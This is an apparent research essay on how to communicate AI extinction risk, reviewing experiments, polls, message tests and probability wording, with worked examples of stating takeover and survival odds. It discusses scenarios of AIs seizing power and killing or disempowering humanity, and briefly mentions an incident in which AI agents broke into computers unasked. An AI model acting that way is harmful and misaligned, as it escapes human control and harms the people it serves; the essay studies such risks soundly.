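Coleman and his colleagues then tried to lower that bar. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority. This made the stakes of extinction more obvious, and their median bar for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But the extra question hardly changed how participants weighed extinction against everyday issues on a scale from −3 to +3 (0.54 without it and 0.64 with it). In another experiment,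 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change priorities either, though it lowered the median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Results from the two control groups suggest that wording may matter more than training. In the first experiment, participants read about a risk that would "certainly" kill the entire world's population, and on average they slightly favoured preventing extinction over the everyday issues. In the second, which described extinction in more general terms, participants on average favoured the everyday issues (−0.68). People may therefore respond more strongly to a description of everyone being killed than to the word "extinction". The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the questionnaires differed in other ways.

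### The claim that extinction talk distracts

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm even if people believe them, because they draw attention away from present risks such as misinformation, biased decisions and the loss of privacy. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments during 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in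 writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed level or rose slightly. The main evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. People in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential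 ones, whatever they had read.

A survey analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), similarly found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation. This is only a correlation, but one would expect the opposite if each fear crowded out the other.

So extinction headlines probably don't make ordinary readers care much less about present harms, at least straight after reading them. But critics usually make a broader argument, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Together, critics say, these effects keep people from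 dealing with present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that extinction talk caused the rise in investment, and think the success of ChatGPT explains it more simply. They add that more money could pay for work on both existential risks and present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle whether extinction talk draws institutions away from present harms, because a person can worry about both at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing on superintelligence has no time left for biased hiring software. Finding out how often that happens would require studying committees and budgets.

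### Whether everyday harms mobilise people better

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction do little to make people act, even if they leave other concerns intact. They think campaigners should talk about jobs, children and relationships to build support for laws that would also reduce catastrophic risk.

Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, so every message appeared about 3,500 times. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored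 highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

This is good evidence that these existential messages were less compelling than the ones about jobs and children, but weaker evidence for the larger conclusion. The method forces people to choose between messages, so one that would move many people can still come last if the others would move them more. The study had no control group that saw no message, and it did not count petitions signed or letters sent. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about existential risk.

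The paper's findings are more mixed than its summary. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the issue with political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore score highest in the test but lead people to retrain instead of writing to Congress.

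Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they apply these theories to AI by inference, without experimental tests.

The first reason fits the results badly. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and messages about children did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, did better than those about existential risk. The third reason looks more plausible, because a parent can easily picture losing a child. If it is right, it will be hard to make people care about permanent disempowerment, because hardly anyone can connect the ownership of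 distant galaxies with their own life.

Research on health campaigns suggests another explanation. Psychologists generally find that frightening messages work better when people also believe they can do something about the danger. A smoker who thinks she can quit may respond to a picture of a diseased lung by quitting, while one who thinks she can't may just look away. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans in one sample thought humanity could take some action to reduce the risk of extinction. But on a seven-point scale of who could meaningfully reduce it, another sample gave governments 5.8 and typical citizens only 3.0. A warning that ends with "everyone dies" may frighten such people without giving them anything to do. Asking them to call their senator before a particular vote would give them a specific action to take, but whether that makes a difference for AI is an open question.

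Even if everyday concerns mobilise people, the laws they demand may not address the larger danger. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over suicides will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later apply to catastrophic risks too. They accept that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Soares similarly warns that arguing about secondary harms leads to the wrong remedies.

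### Trust in the speaker, and a real incident

Company leaders have given some of the most quoted warnings about AI, but they don't persuade everyone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

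For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July seem plausible. Participants also brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, perhaps because the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood.

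The incident probably helped, but comparing two rounds can't show by how much, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and its summary gives no scores or number of participants. The finding is still useful to speakers whom the audience has little reason to trust, since an incident gives people something to judge for themselves. Speakers may also be tempted to exaggerate what the incident shows. The agents broke into computers but hurt nobody, so the attack is good evidence that AIs can do harmful things nobody asked for, and much weaker evidence that they will kill everyone.

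In the first round, participants backed six proposed laws whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" and reports of worrying incidents. They also included more say for citizens over data centres, which someone might support because of electricity bills rather than catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules, and one asked who would oversee the regulators.

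### What polls find

Polls show the same gaps between believing that AI could cause extinction, wanting the government to act, and treating the subject as urgent. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates who saw the same sentence in 2024.

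In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) is struck by how few voters consider AI a top issue. In a national poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Campaign groups report strong support for action. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* puts support for an immediate pause at 64%.

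| Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | A statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like work on pandemics and nuclear war | 70% agreed |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | The same statement | About 40% agreed |
| 3,008 registered US voters, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
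| The same voters | Their two top issues | 6% included AI |
| US adults, Future of Life Institute | An "immediate pause" on developing advanced AI until somebody proves it safe | 64% in favour |

The 70% and 27% figures are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can call it unlikely and still want governments to work on it. Jain's poll let each voter name only two issues, so it doesn't support the headline's claim that voters "don't care". A voter who can't pay her rent may put the cost of living and healthcare first while being quite worried about AI.

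The poll suggests that belief in extinction hardly affects what people put first. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, most (a quarter of all voters) left AI off their list. That leaves about 2% of voters who thought it likely and included AI, or roughly 7% of the believers. Among everyone else, about 5% included AI. Rounding makes both figures rough, but the gap should be far wider if believing in extinction made people treat AI as urgent. A campaign could therefore persuade millions more voters that AI may kill everyone and change almost none of their votes.

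Support for regulation looks more stable. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) mostly asked voters to choose between policy options, each paired with the strongest objection to it, and worded several of the questions in more than one way. The institute reports that support for oversight held up across wordings, and that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. The institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign on AI, so their questions deserve scrutiny. People polled on new and complicated subjects may also make up answers on the spot.

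### What a longer conversation can do

A headline or a poll question takes seconds, but at Harvard Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's objections for 35 and the audience's questions for another 13. Before and after the event, 89 people took the same survey. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they became more confident in their answers.

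Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The share who agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, though it had little room to grow.

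The audience had chosen to attend, only about half of them completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The results show that some people will raise their risk estimates after an hour of argument about extinction, but not which outcome they came to fear, because the survey question combined extinction with the loss of long-term potential.

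### "Existential risk" or "longtermism"

Longtermists think that improving the long-term future is one of the most important things people can do. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander argued that the prospect of dying soon persuades more people than an appeal to the far future. Even people who have never thought about distant generations already want to stay alive.

A psychology professor agreed that the threat of extinction grabs attention, but thought it could leave people who were already convinced burned out or fatalistic. He guessed that many others would respond better to a hopeful picture of the future. He suggested that people who expect to go to heaven may be less afraid of an early death but still care how many people will live after them. He also warned that describing a future of machines spreading through the galaxy would put off religious and conservative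 listeners, some of whom might not think such a future worth saving.

A leading longtermist replied that the best pitch depends on the listener and the setting. He cited tests in which educated members of the public liked messages about unspecified threats to the future. One message was that the yearly risk from any one threat may be small, but "your children or grandchildren" will quite probably face one of them. Another commenter noticed that two of the three best messages were mainly about risk, which seemed to support Alexander. The messages about grandchildren and "our children's children" also concerned people much closer to most listeners than the far-future generations of longtermist philosophy.

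When Rethink Priorities ran its own studies, it noted that this debate had gone on almost entirely without data. In its studies, "longtermism" was consistently less popular than the alternatives. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well, and people generally preferred specific causes, such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness, to broad ideas. In the earlier tests, "global catastrophic risk" had also been more popular than "existential risk".

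Alexander therefore seems to be right that longtermism is a poor opening for most audiences, but the tests don't support replacing it with "existential risk". People can also like a phrase without being persuaded by it, and nobody in this debate cited an experiment in which one group read "AI may kill you" and another read about future generations.

One experiment has indirectly tested whether people are more alarmed when they're told the danger is near. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes the March 2024 experiment, in which participants read that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the early dates weren't significantly more alarmed. Warnings about death might work differently, and some participants may not have believed the dates. Still, adding "within ten years" to a warning may not alarm people much more.

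### Officials and voters

Soares says that elected officials respond better when he talks directly about superintelligence. Existential risk came last in the message test, but participants in that test compared single sentences on a screen. An official who agrees to a meeting is probably already curious, can ask questions, and can judge whether the speaker knows the subject. The Harvard event was closer to such a meeting, and newcomers there moved towards Soares's view.

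His reports come from people who chose to meet him, and mostly describe what they said in private. They are good evidence that a frank warning needn't end a conversation, but much weaker evidence of how officials will vote, since a politician who is personally alarmed still answers to voters, few of whom put AI among their top issues.

### The missing comparison

The surveys that come closest to covering both extinction and disempowerment ask about them in a single question, as the Harvard survey did. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, "replacement" and "extinction" were the top two reasons for not developing advanced AI. Respondents could have taken "replacement" to mean losing their jobs, or they might mind losing their place in the world about as much as dying.

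"Loss of control" is just as ambiguous. One campaigner who talks to voters about AI was surprised to be able to use the phrase, and would not have dared to say that extinction was a bigger worry than unemployment. Someone else pointed out that most voters already have no say in how companies, governments and employers use AI. They may well agree that people are losing control of it, but be thinking of things like the software their employer uses to monitor them.

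A direct test would be simple to run. One group would read that AI will probably kill everyone, another that AI will probably take power permanently but leave people alive and comfortable, and a third would read nothing about AI. Researchers would measure belief, trust in the speaker, support for particular laws and, some weeks later, whether participants had contacted a representative. They should also ask each group what it thought would happen to people, because some readers of the second message may conclude that everyone dies, and others that little will change.

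## How to state a small chance of survival

Most speakers who expect AI to kill everyone allow some chance that it won't. Leaving that chance out overstates their estimate, but mentioning it may lead listeners to imagine a much happier kind of survival than the speaker has in mind. The safest short warning gives separate probabilities for everyone dying and for people living on disempowered, and explains the word "survive" if it uses it.

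### Pets, reserves and stored brains

After a takeover, AIs might keep some people as pets or in a reserve, or store scans of their brains to sell to aliens.

According to Arnold's paraphrase of their book in *The title is reasonable*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would want human pets, and they point out that humans keep dogs as pets but not wolves. An AI that did want human pets might change people as much as dog breeders changed wolves.

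Yudkowsky says he sometimes mentions the chance that AIs will store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. He thinks this covers nearly all the relevant hopes and fears without "weirdness that I don't expect Earthlings to think about validly". Soares was "somewhat persuaded" that never mentioning stored brains could mislead people. He is often happy to add the caveat, but has little sympathy for people who want it every time. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares listed aliens restoring people among several "exotic afterlives" he finds plausible but hasn't felt a need to mention.

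MIRI published its communications strategy on May 29, 2024, and its communications manager answered questions about such cases in the comments on a forum copy. The manager didn't expect audiences to find a sale to aliens reassuring "in any way", and thought explaining it would waste "weirdness points", the limited number of strange claims an audience will put up with. Another commenter thought policymakers wouldn't feel deceived by leaving such cases out unless they had talked for hours or asked about unusual ways people might live.

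A critic replied that the strategy itself had rejected advice to save up credibility by not seeming weird. The critic also objected to Yudkowsky's remark about Earthlings, arguing that people can't claim to be straight talkers if they withhold information when they don't trust the audience to reason about it.

The manager's argument is convincing for stored brains. A senator who learned years later that an adviser had left out the aliens would hardly feel that he had voted the wrong way. The argument is less convincing for people who go on living on Earth under AI rule. That outcome is much easier to explain, and many listeners would consider it far better than death. The manager thought it implausible that AIs would keep people physically alive, because there would almost certainly be a better way to get whatever they wanted than running "human body farms". But this doesn't address Christiano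 and Greenblatt's argument that AIs might spare people out of slight concern for them, rather than because people would be useful.

Greenblatt and MIRI disagree less about the strange cases. Greenblatt would accept "killing all of us" as a description if AIs physically killed everyone and sold scans of a few people. But he also expects some people to physically survive, so he suggested MIRI could say that misaligned AIs would kill "high fractions of humanity, including their children".

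One MIRI employee thought it about as likely as not that AIs would keep no brain scans for long. If they did keep some, the employee saw a less than 1% chance that aliens would buy them and a flourishing human civilisation would follow. Together, these estimates make the chance of a good outcome by this route less than about 0.5%, or one in 200. A speaker who believes this can leave the aliens out of a short warning without misleading anyone much.

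### A shout to a friend

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't intend the book's title to express complete certainty. They compare it to seeing a friend lift a vial of poison to her lips and shouting, "Don't drink that! You'll die!" A brilliant doctor might just save her with an unprecedented cure, but leave her paralysed from the neck down. If even a miraculous rescue would turn out badly, they argue, she has all the more reason not to drink. They liken long discussions of unlikely survival scenarios to playing philosophical games on the deck of the Titanic.

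The comparison is a good defence of a short title. A friend about to drink from the vial needs an immediate warning, and she can ask about probabilities once she has put it down. A reader can likewise consult the book or the website, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will die "with very high probability" unless governments intervene.

But everyone agrees that poison kills, whereas researchers disagree about what superintelligence would do. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at roughly a quarter, so on his estimate survival wouldn't take a miracle. The friend also has nothing to gain by drinking the poison, while a dying patient might gain from an untested drug. That patient would want to know whether the drug kills one patient in four or 99 in 100, and would be angry with a doctor who shouted "You'll die!" in both cases.

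### When "will" can stand for "very probably will"

A commenter in the forum discussion of MIRI's strategy thought that someone who is 99.99% sure of an event can reasonably say it "will happen", provided she gives her real estimate when the question comes up. That seems right, since people say the sun will rise tomorrow without mentioning the chance that it won't. It is less clear how far below 99.99% her estimate could be for this to remain reasonable.

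How to state a small chance of survival depends on what the listeners have to decide. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company could build a superintelligence that would either kill everyone or cure every disease, and each listener has a say in whether to build it. A healthy parent would refuse if the chance of everyone dying were above 1%. Two patients who consider only their own survival would accept more risk. Patient A has a 20% chance of recovering without AI, so he would accept any risk below 80%. Patient B has a 5% chance, so she would accept any risk below 95%.

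| What the listener believes about the chance that everyone dies | Parent (limit 1%) | Patient A (limit 80%) | Patient B (limit 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 75% | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 90% | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| 99.99% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 100%, from "everyone will die" | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Rounding up to "will" changes a listener's decision only if his limit lies between the speaker's real estimate and 100%. It doesn't change the parent's decision at any of these estimates. It changes neither patient's decision at 99.99%, only Patient B's at 90%, and both patients' at 75% or 25%. At 25%, "everyone will die" is also probably false.

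Greenblatt's threshold of 75% for saying "will" is therefore too low for Patient A. A speaker who puts the chance at 90% can say "very probably", which adds only two words. At 75% she can say "probably", and at 25% she can say "there's a one in four chance".

Real people also differ widely in how much risk they would accept. One forum commenter puts the risk of doom this century below 20% and doesn't want to stop AI research, because he expects AI to greatly reduce deaths and make most people much richer. Someone asked whether most people would accept a 20% chance of dying within five years for an 80% chance of a far longer life with radically better technology. This person thought many would, but wouldn't have been surprised if half or more refused. Because people disagree about whether a 20% risk is acceptable, they need to know whether a speaker means 20% or 90%.

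Another commenter proposed saying that AI "might quite possibly kill everyone", because neither side's arguments seemed solid. That wording suits someone who really is unsure. But a speaker who puts the chance at 90% and uses it to sound moderate is understating her estimate. She may mislead the parent, who could easily take "might" to mean about one in a thousand.

### What calibration means

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* cites studies in which people who often use probabilities were well calibrated. When superforecasters said 23% instead of 20%, even the extra digit was informative.

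Nobody can check calibration on a single event. Suppose an event really has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 90%. The Brier score, a common scoring method, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Forecaster who says 60% | Forecaster who says 90% |
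|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Score if it doesn't | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Average over many such events | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The forecaster who says 60% scores better over many events, but the overconfident forecaster has a 60% chance of scoring better on a single event.

Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't happen, we would still learn little about how good most forecasts were. Suppose humanity survives to 2100. Someone who gave extinction a 70% chance also gave survival a 30% chance, so she may not have been far off. Someone who gave extinction a 99.99% chance will look much worse, because she gave survival only one chance in 10,000. And if AIs never take over, nobody will learn whether a takeover would have killed everyone.

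Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. The forum post *a case for nuanced risk assessment* replies that putting a probability on even a unique event helps people communicate their expectations in more detail. Its author manages products at the forecasting site Metaculus and so has some stake in the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check a 70% chance of extinction the way people check weather forecasts. But an official who hears only that the danger is "serious" still has to decide what to do, without knowing whether the speaker means 2% or 90%.

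A listener can check the speaker's record on questions that are settled sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that MIRI's theories and more hopeful ones predict the same events until it is almost too late to act. He therefore suggests asking whether people make specific predictions and offer bets. By that standard, he thinks MIRI does better than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI. However, a good record of predicting next year's AI models is only modest evidence that someone is right about extinction, because the two questions are so different.

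A statement is calibrated, in a different sense from a forecaster, if it leaves the listener with about the same probability as the speaker holds. A campaigner can easily test this by reading her warning to 20 people, asking each of them in how many of 100 possible futures she thinks everyone dies, and comparing their answers with her own estimate. If she means 70 and most of them say 95, she needs to reword the warning, whether or not 70 is correct.

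### What listeners take probability words to mean

Psychologists have studied words such as "likely" for over half a century. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) recounts an early survey in which Sherman Kent found that 23 intelligence officers gave different numbers for words that were common in their own reports. Even among accountants, Germans took probability words in international accounting standards to mean significantly lower chances than Americans did.

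*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes work by Mosteller and Youtz, who combined 20 studies of 52 expressions of probability. They found that different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of the expressions meant, with the notable exception of "possible". A warning that AI could "possibly" kill everyone therefore gives listeners very little idea of the speaker's estimate.

Individuals can disagree about what a probability phrase means even when group averages agree. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) reviews research in which each person ranked the phrases consistently, but different people attached very different numbers to them. In one result, people took "quite likely" to mean 79% on average and the opposite phrase to mean 11%, which adds up to 90% instead of 100%. If listeners treated a warning about AI the same way, "it's quite likely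 that everyone will die" would suggest a 21% chance that somebody lives, while "it's quite unlikely that anyone will live" would suggest 11%, though the speaker might think the two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers have also found that people translate negative wording into numbers less precisely, which is a reason to talk about how likely death is rather than how unlikely survival is.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people took the same probability word to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. With that difference controlled for, they took the word to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. Human extinction would be extremely severe but has never happened, so its severity would raise the probability people infer, while its rarity would lower it. These experiments don't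 show which effect would be stronger.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines each of its probability terms with a numerical range. "Very likely", for example, means at least 90%. In an experiment in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), researchers randomly gave people either the IPCC's terms or matching numbers, and people made a decision for each one. Those given the terms attached very different numbers to the same term. To compare words with numbers fairly, the researchers therefore focused on people whose interpretations matched the numbers the other group saw. A campaigner can't select her audience like that, so if she says "very likely" and means 90%, some people will think she means 60%.

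Speakers keep using words partly because words convey some uncertainty, as *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* notes, but decision-makers prefer numbers because they are easier to compare. Speakers can use both. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* cites studies in which words and numbers together helped people reason about probability. "Probably, by which I mean about 70%" is clumsy but hard to misunderstand. None of these studies was about AI killing everyone, so speakers should still test their own wording.

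### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to tell the public what she expects by 2100. All her numbers are invented. She puts the chance of an AI takeover at 80%, and the chance that everyone dies given a takeover at 90%. To get the chance that AI kills everyone, she multiplies them:

80% × 90% = 72%

She multiplies 80% by the remaining 10% to get an 8% chance of a takeover that leaves some people alive. She thinks people would live decently in a quarter of those futures and badly in the rest. In the 20% of futures without a takeover, she thinks things go well three times in four. In the other quarter, a few people use AI to rule everyone else permanently. For simplicity, she ignores other causes of extinction.

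| Outcome by 2100 | Out of 100 futures |
|---|---|
| AIs take over and everyone dies | 72 |
| AIs take over and some people live, badly | 6 |
| AIs take over and some people live decently | 2 |
| No takeover, but a few people rule the rest permanently | 5 |
| No takeover, and things go well | 15 |

She could truthfully say there is a 10% chance that anyone survives if AI takes over, a 28% chance that AI doesn't kill everyone, a 20% chance that people stay in charge, or a 17% chance that people live decently. A listener who heard only "a small chance of survival" could take it to mean any of these.

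Before publishing, she should check the 80%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest one way to do this. They describe four ways in which humanity might escape destruction by AI:

- Scientific barriers stop AIs from ever becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the dangerous research.
- Powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the AIs that do have such goals.

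Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each of the four works, assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, all four fail only about 6% of the time (50% multiplied by itself four times). For all four to fail 80% of the time, each can have only about a 5% chance of working on average. If the researcher thinks a ban alone has a 30% chance of working, the chance that all four fail can't be higher than 70%, and she should lower her estimate. The check is rough, because Cappelen and colleagues define destruction slightly differently from how she defines a takeover.

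### One sentence, one paragraph, one page

If the researcher has time for only one sentence, she could say:

> I think there's about a 70% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, and about a 10% chance that it takes power permanently but leaves some people alive.

She has rounded 72% and 8% so that they still add up to 80%. Her sentence may lead listeners to assume that the remaining 20% is all good, although a quarter of it is permanent dictatorship. Some will also count the 10% as good news. Because she gives no reasons, listeners can only decide whether to trust her.

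With a paragraph, she can deal with the first two problems and explain where the 70% comes from:

> I think there's about a 70% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100. I put the chance that AIs take power from us at about 80%, and if they do, I think there's a 90% chance they kill everyone. In the other takeovers, some people would survive, but they would never again decide their own future, and most of them would probably have bad lives. There's about a 20% chance that people stay in charge. I think that would probably go well, though a few people might permanently rule the rest of us.

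This version can lead to a different mistake. "Nine times out of ten" is memorable, and a listener who forgets the "if" will report that she puts the chance of extinction at 90%, which is 18 percentage points too high. The paragraph therefore begins with the 70%. If it began with the chance of a takeover, a journalist who quoted only the first two numbers would leave out the total.

On a full page she can also explain how unsure she is and what would change her mind:

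> I think there's about a 70% chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2100, about a 10% chance that AIs will have taken power for good and left some people alive, and about a 20% chance that people will still be in charge. The 70% combines two judgements. I put the chance of a takeover at 80%, because companies are racing to build AIs that they don't know how to control. I put the chance that a takeover would kill everyone at 90%, because the AIs would have other uses for the land and sunlight we need, and little reason to save us. I could easily be wrong about both. The first might be 60% or 95%, and the second 70% or 98%, so the chance that AI kills us all could reasonably be anywhere from about 40% to a little over 90%. The 10% is little comfort, because in those futures I'd expect about half of us to die, and the rest could never remove the AIs from power. In three cases out of four,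 I think the survivors would live badly, perhaps in captivity. If people stay in charge, I think things would probably go well, but there's about a one in four chance that a few people would rule everyone else for good. All these estimates assume that companies carry on as they are. I'm asking governments to halt work on the most powerful AIs until researchers can show that they're safe, because I think that would cut the chance of a takeover to 20% and the chance that AI kills everyone to about 18%.

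Few people will read the whole page. An opponent can quote the range as proof that she doesn't know what she is talking about, and a supporter can quote only its upper end. The multiplication may also make her guesses look like measurements, although the answer is no more reliable than the two judgements behind it. The last paragraph is worth the extra length because it gives readers something to support and shows that the 70% depends on what people do.

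Someone who doesn't trust her own numbers could report what experts think instead. One forum commenter suggested saying that some experts put the risk at 99% and others at 1%, so "we collectively just don't know". The commenter thought an estimate of around 50% would alarm people enough. This approach avoids an argument over whether 99% is too high. But a speaker who believes the risk is 99% would mislead her listeners if she let them think 50% was her own estimate. Quoting only the two extremes also leaves out the many experts who give figures in between.

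### What the word "survive" suggests

When people hear that someone survived a car crash, they usually imagine her recovering and going home. In one version of the poison comparison, though, the friend survives but is paralysed from the neck down. If people imagine a recovery like the crash survivor's after an AI takeover, they will be far more hopeful than the speaker is.

Writers on AI use the word "survival" in several ways. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and a loss of autonomy as failures to survive, but they don't count AI rule that leaves people much freedom in their personal lives. Forethought's *Better Futures* defines "surviving" more strictly, as getting through this century without losing nearly all of the future's value.

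These definitions give the researcher three chances of survival. If survival means only that some people are alive, the chance is 28%. By Cappelen and colleagues' definition, it is about 22%, assuming that the people who live badly under AI rule have lost their autonomy and those who live decently haven't. By Forethought's definition, it is about 15%, assuming that both AI rule and permanent dictatorship destroy nearly all the future's value.

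Even by the strictest definition, survival needn't mean a good future. *Better futures* sets out the view that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century but, if it survives, should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Someone who heard only the 80% figure would probably think most of what matters was safe.

Arnold makes a similar distinction in *The title is reasonable*. He can see a more than 9% chance that AIs would be nice enough for something "interesting-ish" to happen to people, but he doesn't see a more than 9% chance that the result would be anything other than extremely bad. If he reported only the first figure as the chance that people survive, many listeners would take it for the chance of a good outcome.

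"Humanity might survive" also sounds like "you might survive", which is less likely. In the researcher's example, some people are alive in 28 of 100 futures. AIs have taken over in eight of those 28, killing about half of everyone. A listener's own chance of not being killed by AIs is therefore 20% plus half of 8%, or 24%. If only one person in a thousand lived through those takeovers, the listener's chance would be barely above 20%, while humanity's would still be 28%.

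Kokotajlo gave a short statement of his views that avoids false comfort. He wrote that he thinks literal extinction is less than 50% likely, but that this is "cold comfort" because some plausible alternatives are so bad. He put the chance of something comparably bad at more than 50%. Until then, a regular reader of his posts had been sure that he considered extinction the most likely existential catastrophe.
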